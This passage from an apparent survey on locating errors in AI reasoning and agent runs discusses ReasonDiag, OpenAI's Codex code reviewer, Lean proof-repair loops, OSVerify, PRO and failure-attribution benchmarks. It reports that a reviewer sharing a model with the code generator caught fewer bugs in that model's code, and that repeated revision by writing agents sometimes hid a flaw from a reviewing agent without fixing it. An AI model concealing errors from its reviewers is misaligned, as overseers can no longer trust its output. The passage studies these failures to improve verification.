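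A single mistake by the fact-checker can produce many false flags. One trace contains the statement that any sum of consecutive whole numbers is a difference of two triangular numbers, which are the sums 1, 1 + 2, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on. This is true. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 is the sum of the numbers up to 6 minus the sum of those up to 3, or 21 − 6. The fact-checker found a related but different claim on the web, treated it as a refutation and marked the statement false. ReasonDiag then flagged 18 consecutive steps because of that mistake. Across all the traces, 44% of the false flags were inherited in this way.

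A reader who checked the 18 flags one at a time would waste a lot of effort and might take the number of flags as evidence of a real error. ReasonDiag draws the links between steps, so a reader can go back to the statement where the flags start, see that it is true and dismiss the rest. The links also help readers trace real errors. A mathematics student followed them from the final answer of a 97-step calculation to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed one from the thousands digit without reducing that digit. The display should therefore show a human checker only the earliest flag in each chain until the checker has judged it.

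Sixteen users rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The evaluation relies on such ratings and on case studies, and doesn't compare users' accuracy with and without the tool. Given the Magentic-UI result, high ratings are weak evidence that users found the right step. One user said that working out why a flagged step was wrong still took a fair amount of reasoning.

### Missed bugs and false alarms in deployed code review

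Programmers already use model-written criticism on a large scale. Saunders and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models write critiques to help human evaluators find flaws. In June 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT applied the idea to code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, credits CriticGPT with shaping its methods but considers it unsuitable for practical use because it was designed for simpler tasks. CriticGPT's successor, part of OpenAI's Codex coding system, can read the whole code base and run programs. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

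OpenAI made the opposite choice to ReasonDiag's and accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that developers bypass a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth more than it costs. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is correct, *S* the cost it saves if it is, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the further cost of a false alarm. The expected benefit is

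*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

and it is positive when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. For a blemish that would cost 10 minutes, the chance has to be at least 75%. A tool with three correct flags in ten, which is about ReasonDiag's rate, pays off at these costs only if each real error it finds saves 40 minutes or more.

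The right balance between catching errors and avoiding false alarms therefore depends on how much harm an error would do. Developers can instruct the Codex reviewer to report only critical faults, everything it finds, or something in between. With access to the whole code base and the ability to run code, the reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

It is easy to underestimate how long it takes to check a comment. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) reports that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Several times, Trębacz thought a comment on familiar code was wrong and learned only after an hour's work that it was right. If checking takes an hour, a comment about a bug that would waste an hour saves no time, even if it is certain to be correct. A reviewer in a hurry will also reject some good comments.

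Developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments are positive. Developers therefore find the comments useful, but these figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee, and Trębacz sees people beginning to do so. The reviewer and the code generator also use the same underlying model, and in tests on known bugs the reviewer caught a smaller share in Codex's code than in code written by people. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself. The developer sees no warning on the other 64%, and because the reviewer is tuned to avoid false alarms, the lack of a comment is only modest evidence that the code is sound.

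## Mathematical proofs: checkers that find the gap and models that fill it

A formal proof checker gives a much stronger guarantee than OpenAI's code reviewer. If it accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms, and if it rejects one, it reports where the check failed. The best-known checker is Lean, a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a small program called the kernel can verify. Its users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved theorems.

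When Lean reports an error in a proof, nobody has to read the proof to locate it. People still have to judge the statement of the theorem and the many proofs that exist only in ordinary prose.

### How a repair loop uses Lean's error messages

An engineer can show that a robot never enters an unsafe region by finding a barrier function. This is a formula that is at least zero wherever the robot may start, negative throughout the unsafe region, and increasing as the robot moves whenever it equals zero, so the robot can never cross to the negative side. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a model propose such formulas and then prove the inequalities they must satisfy. Automatic solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions for the 81 systems that the program verified. The other 43 went to Lean, with a repair loop.

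1. The program writes the definitions, the hypotheses and the theorem statement in Lean and freezes them. The model may write only the proof.
2. Lean checks the proof. If it fails, the program returns the type of failure, its location and whatever remains to be proved. If the model has cited a lemma that doesn't exist, the program also searches Mathlib for likely replacements.
3. The model revises the failing part of its previous proof, and Lean checks the result.
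4. The program accepts a proof only if it proves the frozen statement without extra axioms or placeholders. (Lean's placeholder, "sorry", lets an author leave a claim unproved for the time being.)

The loop stops after six rounds or 15 minutes. In one example, the barrier function was 1 − *x*₁² − *x*₂², and the model had to prove that it increases everywhere on the unit circle. One solver could handle the cosine in this condition, and it ran out of time. The model's first two Lean proofs failed, on a lemma name that doesn't exist and on a mismatched argument. The third passed. It shows that the rate of increase on the circle is

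2*x*₁²/(1 + *x*₁²) + 2*x*₂²/(1 + *x*₂²) + *q* *x*₁*x*₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos *x*₁)*x*₂²

with *q* = *x*₁²/5 − 7/5. The first two terms add up to at least 1, the third is at least −7/10 and the fourth is never negative, so the total is at least 3/10. Both failures were slips in writing Lean, which is the kind of error that models usually fix once they know where it is.

Cao and colleagues also measured how much the error information helps. They restarted the loop from each of 26 failed first attempts with three kinds of feedback. The averages count unrepaired proofs as 900 seconds.

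| Feedback after a failed attempt | Proofs repaired (of 26) | Average rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the attempt failed | 1 | 3.58 | 874 seconds |
| Lean's full, unprocessed output | 17 | 2.35 | 491 seconds |
| Type of failure, location and remaining goal | 21 | 2.19 | 407 seconds |

Nearly all of the gain came from giving the model Lean's output in any form. The further gain from sorting that output is less certain, partly because the 26 attempts came from systems on which the loop with sorted feedback had already repaired at least one proof. The experiment also doesn't show how much the error's location and the error message each helped, since the model received either both or neither.

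### Repairing a plan without rewriting it

For longer proofs, mathematicians and AI systems often first write a blueprint, a graph of formal statements that records which lemmas each proof is meant to use. *BlueprintRepair* (Khrulev, 2026) planted defects in small blueprints to create 142 failed ones, each with up to eight statements, and compared three ways for a model to edit them. The first offers ten fixed operations, such as weakening a lemma, adding a missing hypothesis, splitting a statement in two or writing one proof. Each operation leaves everything else unchanged, and none can change the target theorem. The second lets the model replace passages of the Lean file, and the third has it rewrite the whole file. The model saw the same feedback in all three.

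In one case, the blueprint consisted of a single unproved statement, that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every natural number *n*. The model tried to split the statement into a base case and an induction step, but the program refused the edit because it used a forbidden shortcut. On the second try, Lean accepted the base case, which the model never had to change again, but rejected the proof of the induction step. A new proof of that step also failed, and the next one passed. The fifth edit combined the two parts into a proof of the original statement.

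With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the fixed operations repaired 104 blueprints, passage edits repaired 109 and full rewrites repaired 104, differences small enough to be due to chance. Per repaired blueprint, passage edits cost 1.30 times as much as the fixed operations, and full rewrites cost 2.06 times as much. Keeping the accepted parts therefore made repair cheaper but not noticeably more likely to succeed.

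Success depended much more on the type of failure. When a single statement or link in the blueprint was wrong, the model repaired 79 to 81 of 91 cases, depending on how it edited. When the plan was correct but a proof was missing, it completed only 13 to 18 of 39. Lean could locate both types of failure, but a missing proof required the model to supply a new argument.

The repairs of false lemmas also benefited from information that a prover may lack in practice. Khrulev had Lean disprove each planted false lemma in advance, and the feedback marked the lemma as refuted. Without a disproof, Lean would report only that the proof had failed, and a model might spend many rounds trying to prove a false lemma.

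### When the formal statement is wrong

Freezing the theorem statement stops a model from proving something easier than what people asked for, but it also prevents the loop from repairing a statement that doesn't match what its author meant. Lean cannot locate this kind of error because it has no access to the intended meaning.

Such errors are common. FormalConjectures is a public collection of formal statements, mostly of open problems. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) report in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* that on 2 October 2026 the collection held 3,604 statements and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for statements that did not match their intended meaning. That is about one fix for every seven statements. The share of statements with errors could be higher or lower, since one statement can need several fixes and nobody knows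 how many errors remain.

Browning and colleagues spent ten months writing formal versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. They reviewed each one in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit them. The audits found mistakes in the formal statements for 11 of the papers. For another seven, the published theorem was false as stated because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

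One of those theorems puts an upper limit on a probability that is always greater than zero. The limit is a multiple of log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number that depends on the problem. If ℓ = 1, the limit is zero and the theorem fails, but the paper doesn't state that ℓ must be at least 2. A repair loop given the printed version would never find a proof, and Lean would report every failure as a fault in the model's latest attempt. The opposite mistake, a formal statement weaker than the author intended, is harder to notice because a model may prove it easily and Lean will accept the proof.

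The audit prompt asked the models to test special cases and to look for an unexpectedly short proof or disproof, either of which suggests that a statement is wrong. People then reviewed every finding. When an earlier manual review found problems in a published statement, Browning and colleagues asked the paper's authors what they had meant. A model can locate a suspicious statement, but repairing it may require information that only its author has.

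By 2 October, less than seven weeks after the statements went online, teams with AI provers had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50. Proving a correct statement may soon take less human time than checking that the statement is correct. Famous results need this check too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and that mathematicians still disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

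### Searching a prose proof and confirming what turns up

Lean's kernel checks formal proofs by fixed rules, but a person or model has to check a prose proof without fixed rules for deciding which steps are acceptable. OSVerify, which Nie and colleagues built to check prose proofs, uses separate model calls to search for errors and to confirm them.

1. A proposer reads the whole solution, then splits it into two parts and each part into two more. It lists possible errors in every part, with the full solution still in view.
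2. A validator receives the solution and one proposed error at a time. It decides whether the error is unreal, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution, and it does this 16 times for each error.
3. The system rejects the solution if the share of "serious" votes for any one error reaches a set threshold.

The proposer can raise some false alarms because the validator should dismiss them. In a test on research-level proofs, Nie and colleagues used the same model, gpt-oss-120b, to judge whole solutions and individual proposed errors. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model gives a faulty item a higher score than a sound one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. This supports the idea that confirming an error is easier than finding it, although people labelled the solutions while another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the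 proposed errors.

Correct solutions to hard problems are rare, so Nie and colleagues limit how many of them the system may reject and then try to reject as many wrong ones as possible. If *p* is the share of solutions that are valid, *T* the share of invalid ones rejected and *F* the share of valid ones rejected, the number of solutions an expert must read to find a valid one is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*)/[*p*(1 − *F*)]

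The table gives rejection rates for 59 invalid solutions to research problems, with false rejections held to at most 5% of valid solutions. The last column applies the formula to a case where one solution in 20 is valid and *F* is 5%.

| Filter | Invalid solutions rejected | Solutions read per valid one found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 9.4 |
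| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 62.3% | 8.5 |

The filter would save an expert more than half of the reading, but over a third of the invalid solutions would still get through. The rates are somewhat optimistic because Nie and colleagues chose the rejection threshold using the test solutions. When they set it using separate competition problems, the untrained system rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones.

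An error located in a prose proof is most useful when it comes with a reason that others can check. While preparing their test data, Nie and colleagues found that five of the 42 solutions that experts had marked fully correct in *Hard2Verify* were wrong. One concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution asserted that every cut must run all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips. Cutting a square in half horizontally, then cutting only the lower half vertically, gives a counterexample. The vertical cut ends at a point that is a corner of just two pieces, so the division is allowed, but the pieces are not parallel strips. Anyone can confirm the error from this example without reading the rest of the proof. Repairing the proof is harder because its later steps count moves within the strips.

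### Errors that other reviews missed

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with frontier models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area of mathematics. It found at least one nontrivial mistake in every preprint that OpenAI's internal models had missed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision. The experts therefore spent their time checking specific objections, which is the intended division of labour. The results don't include how many objections the experts dismissed, so they don't show how much time the system saved.

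Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, describes a case in which one repair was not enough. GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of the mathematician Kamnitzer's conjecture that two different constructions of a basis give the same result. OpenAI's Codex reviewed the draft, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. Liu doesn't say whether the second error was already in the first draft. If it was, a check of only the repaired passage would have missed it.

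In another case, leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. They found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. This suggests that how the search is organised can matter more than how strong the model is, but developers tend to report the cases in which their system did well.

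Models can also find and repair errors in a proof with people checking only the final result. Nie and colleagues paired OSVerify with an agent that writes proofs, without using a formal checker. The combined system proved three open statements related to the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking several areas of mathematics, and experts later confirmed the proofs.

Such loops carry a risk that Lean's fixed rules largely avoid. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind research assistant in which some AI agents write arguments and others review them. When a writing agent could not fix a flaw, repeated revision sometimes hid the error from the reviewing agent without removing it. Zheng and colleagues say this was relatively rare. In other cases the agents never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each round. An expert who sees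 only the final version may therefore find it harder to check than the first draft.

### A gap that a mathematician filled

In the same assistant's best-documented success, the AI located the gap and the mathematician filled it. The question was Problem 21.10 in the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open problems about groups. A presentation describes a group by listing generators and the relations they satisfy. A presentation of a finite group is "just finite" if removing any one relation makes the group infinite. The problem is to determine whether every finite group has such a presentation.

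Lackenby (2026), in *Every Finite Group Admits a Just Finite Presentation*, proves that the answer is yes. The main idea came from the AI. It starts with a presentation that has no redundant relation and replaces each relation *r* = 1 with two relations that involve a new generator *b*:

*r*⁻¹*br* = *b*² and *b*⁻¹*rb* = *r*²

Together they force both *r* and *b* to equal 1, so the group stays the same. If one of them is missing, the group should become infinite.

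To prove this for the second relation, the system treated the new group as two smaller groups joined along the part generated by *r*. The new group is infinite as long as that shared part is not the whole of either smaller group. A reviewing agent found that the proof did not rule out *r* generating the whole first group. The system could not close this gap and marked its own proof as incorrect.

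Lackenby read the attempt anyway and thought it contained a "really, really clever proof strategy". The reviewer's criticism then made Lackenby think, "Hang on a second, I know how to fill that gap." If *r* generates the whole first group, that group is cyclic (generated by a single element), and so the original group is cyclic too. The problematic case can therefore arise only for cyclic groups, which the published proof handles separately. For a cyclic group with *n* elements, it uses the relations *x*ⁿ⁺³ = *y*³ and *x*ⁿ⁺⁴ = *y*⁴, which together give *x* = *y* and *x*ⁿ = 1.

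The AI confirmed the fix and wrote up the proof. Lackenby then generalised the result, and a final AI review found two minor issues.

This case is evidence against always giving the repair to the model. The model had done nearly all of the work and had the exact location of the gap, but it didn't find the short separate argument that would fix it. Knowing where the gap was reduced the failed proof to a small problem in Lackenby's own field. Lackenby thinks the system works best for users who know the area, and Zheng and colleagues report that other mathematicians found it less useful.

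### An objection to a misread formula

An objection can be precise and well argued and still be wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined the reviews of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August 2026. In an early audit of one proof, about repeated quantum games, the reviewer objected that a lemma had a condition the wrong way round. The condition required the average of certain probabilities to exceed a threshold δ:

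(1/(*n* − |*D*|)) Σ P(W̅ᵢ | W_D) > δ

The bar over Wᵢ means "not", so these are probabilities of failure. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned them into probabilities of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and one could construct a counterexample to that formula. The auditors withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset manuscript, which included the bar.

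If someone had sent this objection to the model for repair, the model might have rewritten a correct lemma. A second check might not have helped, because a validator working from the same extracted text would probably have confirmed the objection. Anyone acting on an objection that depends on a sign, an index or a bar should first compare it with the original document.

All ten main results also had formal proofs in Lean with no placeholders. This gave some reason to think the theorem itself was true, but it did not settle the objection, because a prose proof of a true theorem can still contain a false step.

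A reviewer may also identify a passage that they cannot verify but have not found to be false. One reviewer of another of the ten proofs called for major revision because several analytic steps were too compressed to check, but offered no counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification, distinct from a confirmed error, an unjustified necessary step, and a missing calculation that a reader can recover. The model has to change the argument to repair a false step, but if a step is only too compressed, it should first write out the missing reasoning and leave the claim as it is.

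## Errors that surface late or are spread over many steps

The origin of an error is the step that introduces it, and its exposure is the first step at which a reader can see that something is wrong. In the word-sorting puzzle these are the same step, because anyone who compares step 4 with the question can see that a word is missing. But a false assumption can lead to many reasonable-looking steps before anything contradicts it, and a verifier that reports the contradiction then sends the model back to the wrong step. Some errors can't be traced to a single step, because they come from something missing from the trace or from many small misjudgements.

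### Why cutting at the exposure fails

Suppose a 600-litre tank holds 150 litres. A pump adds 20 litres a minute and a leak loses 5. A model has to work out how long the tank takes to fill, and writes:

1. The tank needs another 450 litres.
2. The water rises by 20 litres a minute.
3. Filling the tank therefore takes 22.5 minutes.
4. The leak loses 112.5 litres in that time, so the tank is not full after 22.5 minutes.

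The error shows in step 4, which contradicts step 3, but it starts in step 2, which gets the rate wrong. The water rises by 15 litres a minute. If a verifier reports step 4, the program keeps steps 1 to 3 and the model continues from the wrong rate. The model might then add the time the pump needs to replace 112.5 litres and answer 28.1 minutes. If the program cuts before step 2 instead, the model can subtract the leak first and get the right answer, 30 minutes. This fits Samanta and colleagues' finding that repairs succeed far more often from a clean prefix.

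AI agents can take many steps after making an error before it becomes visible. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, with a median length of 27 steps. Two annotators labelled each run, starting from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign of failure typically came around step 16.

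In one of these runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without an error message. GPT-5 assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. It got its first error message at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository there. Going back to step 22 would have kept all the misplaced pages.

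### Testing a step against what follows it

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* proposes a method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), that uses later steps as evidence about earlier ones. PRO applies two tests to each step. The incoming test asks whether the step follows from the problem and the steps before it. The outgoing test asks whether the step is a valid basis for the next one. If *I*ᵢ and *O*ᵢ are 1 when step *i* passes these tests and 0 when it fails, the set of mismatches in a trace of *n* steps is

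*M* = {*i* < *n* : *I*ᵢ = 1 and *O*ᵢ = 0}

In the tank trace, step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 contradicts it, so step 3 is a mismatch.

Ordinary step-by-step checkers apply only the incoming test, and the paper proves that this cannot reveal every mismatch. Suppose every step in two traces passes the incoming test, but step 1 fails the outgoing test in one trace and no step fails it in the other. A rule that uses only the results of the incoming tests has the same information about both traces, so it must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. The traces differ in what comes after step 1, which the rule does not examine.

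The proof covers mismatches, which show where an error starts to cause trouble, but it doesn't cover where the error originated. It also assumes that a faulty step can pass the incoming test. A perfect incoming test would have rejected step 2 of the tank trace, because the problem mentions the leak. The practical case for looking ahead therefore depends on how often real verifiers accept such steps.

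PRO needs further work to get from a mismatch to an origin.

1. It goes through the trace in order, applying both tests.
2. When it meets a mismatch, it splits the step and its successor into smaller pieces and checks them again, because a step that packs several operations together can look inconsistent when it isn't. The first failure to survive this check counts as the exposure.
3. A model draws up a shortlist of up to five possible origins.
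4. PRO rewrites each of these steps and repeats the two tests. A rewrite that removes the inconsistency is evidence that the error began there.
5. A model weighs this evidence, along with the order of the steps, and names the origin.

The table compares PRO with a checker that only works forwards. Each range covers the same four open-weight models.

| Material | Measure | Forward-only checker | PRO |
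|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | First errors located | 68–80% | 68–81% |
| Grade-school mathematics | Sound traces passed | 93–97% | 91–95% |
| Medical reasoning | First errors located | 12–34% | 27–42% |
| Medical reasoning | Sound traces passed | 59–88% | 49–87% |

PRO hardly helps in mathematics. In medicine, where the experimenters had planted the errors, it raised the share of errors located by 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, but lowered the share of error-free traces accepted by 2 to 11 points. Half of the medical traces were faulty. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO would add more false flags than located errors if fewer than about 46% of traces were faulty.

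One of the medical traces concerns a boy with type 1 diabetes. In step 2, the model makes an unsupported claim about the cause, and in steps 3 and 4 it correctly describes the genes and immune cells involved. The first obvious error comes in step 5, which mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". (Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug that makes patients pass more urine.) The forward-only checker placed the error at step 5, while PRO placed it at step 2.

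On an arithmetic task that comes in different sizes, PRO did better relative to the forward-only checker as the reasoning got deeper. PRO scored 98.4% at the smallest size, compared with 99.4% for the forward-only checker, and 56.5% at the largest, compared with 46.6%. This is consistent with errors surfacing later in deeper problems, although both methods did much worse on those problems.

Noticing an inconsistency is easier than locating the error that caused it. In mathematics, with Qwen2.5-32B, the complete method located 68.1% of the errors. Removing only the final comparison of possible origins lowered this to 44.9%, which was below the 56.3% located when the outgoing test, the splitting and the comparison were all removed.

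### When annotators disagree by more than 20 steps

For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed agent runs, averaging 156 steps, and had 22 graduate students look for the root of each failure. The paper defines the root as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error still unrepaired when the run ends. Steps that only act on the error, pass it on or expose it don't count. The median run continued for 48 steps after the root, and more than a quarter continued for over 100.

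In one run, a team of agents planned a trip. At step 73, the agent in charge of lodging began recording nightly prices as two-night totals. A later check corrected an arithmetic mistake in the food and activities budget but left the lodging total unchanged. A reader who saw that correction might well have assumed somebody had already checked the budget.

Zhang and colleagues had answers from more than one student for 294 runs, which gave 310 pairs to compare. The two students marked the same step in 40.3% of pairs, were within five steps of each other in 50.3%, and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Yeadon and colleagues' physicists agreed on the exact step about as often, but when they disagreed, they were more often only one step apart. In long agent runs, cutting one step before the marked one therefore gives little protection. Cutting at the earlier of two marks is still safer for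 the prefix, but it can discard dozens of sound steps.

Some of this disagreement may be legitimate. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a task often has several valid solutions, so experts who favor different strategies can reasonably blame different steps. It recommends asking for a set of steps, each with a reason. In *LongRCA Bench*, two experts reviewed the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity or inadequate labels.

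Models did poorly against the final labels. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the exact root error in 7.6% of runs when it read the whole log at once. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 24.1% with a method that first retrieves suspicious steps, then checks whether the mistake was already in the instructions the agent received. On a sample of 200 runs, the method reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. Premise 2, that models locate errors badly, therefore still holds for long agent runs. Premise 3 is harder to defend, since a single human annotator is not very reliable here either.

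### Tracing backwards and keeping track of what is established

Annotators can agree better when they have a procedure and more information. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) labelled failed runs by coding agents by working backwards from the failing test. They found the step that had produced the failure, asked which earlier decision had led to that step, and repeated the question until the steps before it contained no error. In the tank trace, this procedure leads from the conflict in step 4 to the time in step 3 and then to the rate in step 2, where it stops because step 1 is correct.

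Two annotators independently labeled a random 15% of runs, and their agreement on the critical step was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The procedure may not be the only reason they agreed, since the annotators were the researchers themselves, had a reference solution, could run the code, and each saw 15 attempts at the same task.

The CodeTracer program automates part of this work. It arranges a run as a tree, in which steps that only inspect files stay on the same level and steps that change something start a new level. A model then searches the tree for the stage of work responsible for the failure and the faulty steps within it. CodeTracer instructs the model to keep looking after it finds the first error. With CodeTracer, models had an F1 score of 46–48% for finding the faulty steps, compared with 16–19% when the same models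 read the raw logs, and they read less text.

A verifier can also work forwards if it keeps a record of what each step has established. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for long reasoning traces on puzzles. A model translates each step into a standard operation, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis or closing off a line of reasoning. An ordinary program applies these operations to a tree of intermediate results, then uses fixed rules to find steps that conflict with the tree.

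In one trace about a logic puzzle, the reasoning model split the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 90, it contradicted its assumption for the first case. A process reward model missed this error and instead flagged step 112, where the reasoning model had corrected it by abandoning the first case.

Across three kinds of puzzle, human reviewers confirmed 78% of the deductions that ARBOR flagged as unsupported, and ARBOR found 80% of those that the reviewers judged unsupported. Both figures were 9% for the process reward model. The model that wrote the traces caught its own impossible deductions less than a third of the time. However, ARBOR works only where a program can compute whether a deduction is valid and whether a solution is still reachable, which excludes proofs, open-ended arguments and most agent work. Li, Wang and colleagues also tuned it to a single family of models.

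### The first error or the one that matters

Most false steps in a long trace may have no bearing on the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps depend on one another in 1,260 traces. For reasoning models working on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, 79.6% of false steps never fed into the final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. The exact shares are uncertain because other models did most of the mapping and judged the steps, with people checking samples.

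Many of the unused errors are in lines of reasoning that the model dropped. Models also revise earlier steps, and when they did so explicitly, the new version was right 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. Some false statements are deliberate, as when a model assumes something to refute it. A verifier that reports the first false statement in such a trace will often report something harmless, and cutting the trace there would discard the useful work that came later.

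A better target for backtracking is the earliest false step that the answer depends on and the model never repairs. It is close to the root in *LongRCA Bench*, and a verifier can look for it by tracing backwards from the answer. In a short derivation where every step uses the one before, it is the first error. In a long trace, the verifier has to work out what the answer depends on. This takes time, but the verifier doesn't have to judge every abandoned attempt.

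There are two objections to ignoring everything else. First, an overseer who has to rely on the argument needs to know about a false step that contributes to a correct answer, which is also why the physicists marked such steps. Second, a false step can influence the result without being one of its premises. In the puzzle traces, models sometimes rejected a line of reasoning that would have solved the puzzle, and they rarely came back to it. A map of premises could easily list such a mistake as unused. Li, Wang and colleagues estimate that it typically wasted 37.5% of the trace, though it did not make a wrong answer more likely.

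One can measure how much a step matters by letting the agent continue from it many times, much as OmegaPRM tests a prefix by completing it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did so for 47 failed runs by a coding agent. They restored its files and messages as they stood after a given step, let it carry on, and counted how often it succeeded. If *V*(*h*ₜ) is the chance of success after step *t*, the loss at that step is

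Δₜ = *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ)

In a failed run, these losses add up to the agent's initial chance of success. In one example, a search command at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of a program, and its successes fell from 9 out of 32 attempts to none.

Shen and colleagues then had four OpenAI models name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the models' 188 answers picked the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. At about two thirds of the steps they named, it did not fall at all. A human annotator did somewhat better, but 5 of the 10 steps tested still showed no fall.

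The labels may still be correct, since a false statement is harmless if the agent usually recovers from it, and an agent can go wrong by reading the wrong file without stating anything false. But if the aim is to repair the run, a step that causes no loss is a poor place to intervene. The largest loss typically came about a quarter of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. Measuring the losses instead of relying on labels takes a lot of computation, about 331 continuations per run, and requires an automatic test of success.

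### Failures with no single location

In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the agent's chances fell over several steps. Even the full measuring procedure often fails to identify the worst step. When Shen and colleagues simulated it on their own curves, it recovered the exact step only 28% of the time. Asking a verifier for one faulty step when the decline is gradual is likely to produce an arbitrary answer, which may partly explain why annotators disagree so much.

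A trace can contain several independent errors, such as a misread figure, a wrong unit and a forgotten condition. Suppose the verifier and the model together have a 0.8 probability of locating and repairing each error, independently of the others. Their chance of fixing all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. With ten errors, it falls to 11%. A second round raises the chance of fixing each error to 96% and of fixing all three to 88%, provided that someone notices the errors remaining after the first round.

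Backtracking only partly changes this calculation. Cutting at the first error also deletes the other two, but the model then has to work through the same difficulties again and may go wrong for the same reasons. A verifier that has already read to the end should therefore list every error it found and what is wrong with each, so that whoever checks the new version knows where to look.

If the fault is an omission, every sentence in the trace can be true. Zhao and colleagues attribute 14.9% of the failures they studied to a requirement that the agent ignored or forgot. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening steps of runs and judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. It recognised 3% of the failures caused by ignored requirements when it had only the task's name, and 22% when it also had a list of the core requirements. The verifier should report the missing premise or requirement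 and the earliest step that should have taken it into account. It needs a source of requirements other than the trace to do this, because it can't learn of a condition from a trace that omits it.

A false premise is harder to see because it makes the later steps look right. The same study attributes 30.7% of failures to false premises, more than to any other cause. One agent had to create a shared folder in a protected location. According to the log, it was already running as the administrator, but it got the message "sudo: not found", which means a program for obtaining administrator rights is missing, and concluded that it lacked permission. It then built the folder in its own home directory, where it set the access rules correctly and checked them.

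In a case like this, someone can point to the step where the premise came in if the agent wrote it down. If the framing came from how the agent understood the question, there may be no such step. Pointing to a visible symptom can make matters worse. After the point of no recovery, 24% of the failed runs consisted mainly of attempts to repair the wrong problem, and these accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. A verifier is more useful when it names the assumption and suggests a way to test it. Here, the agent could have asked the system which user it was running as.

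Many small biases can add up to a large error even though each step is defensible. Suppose an estimate multiplies ten quantities, and the model chooses a value for each that is 5% too high. The result is 63% too high (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A verifier checking each step separately may reasonably pass all ten, and correcting any one of them would still leave the estimate 55% too high. It would be more useful for the verifier to report that all the values are on the high side and ask the model to redo the whole estimate, preferably by a method that doesn't reuse the same inputs.

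Asking the model to redo a region also suits agents that get stuck. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes errors that cascade through dependent steps from errors that persist because the agents keep repeating an unresolved loop. Each pass through a loop repeats the same fault, so a verifier can mark the whole loop more reliably than any step in it. Naming a stage of work, as CodeTracer does, serves the same purpose.

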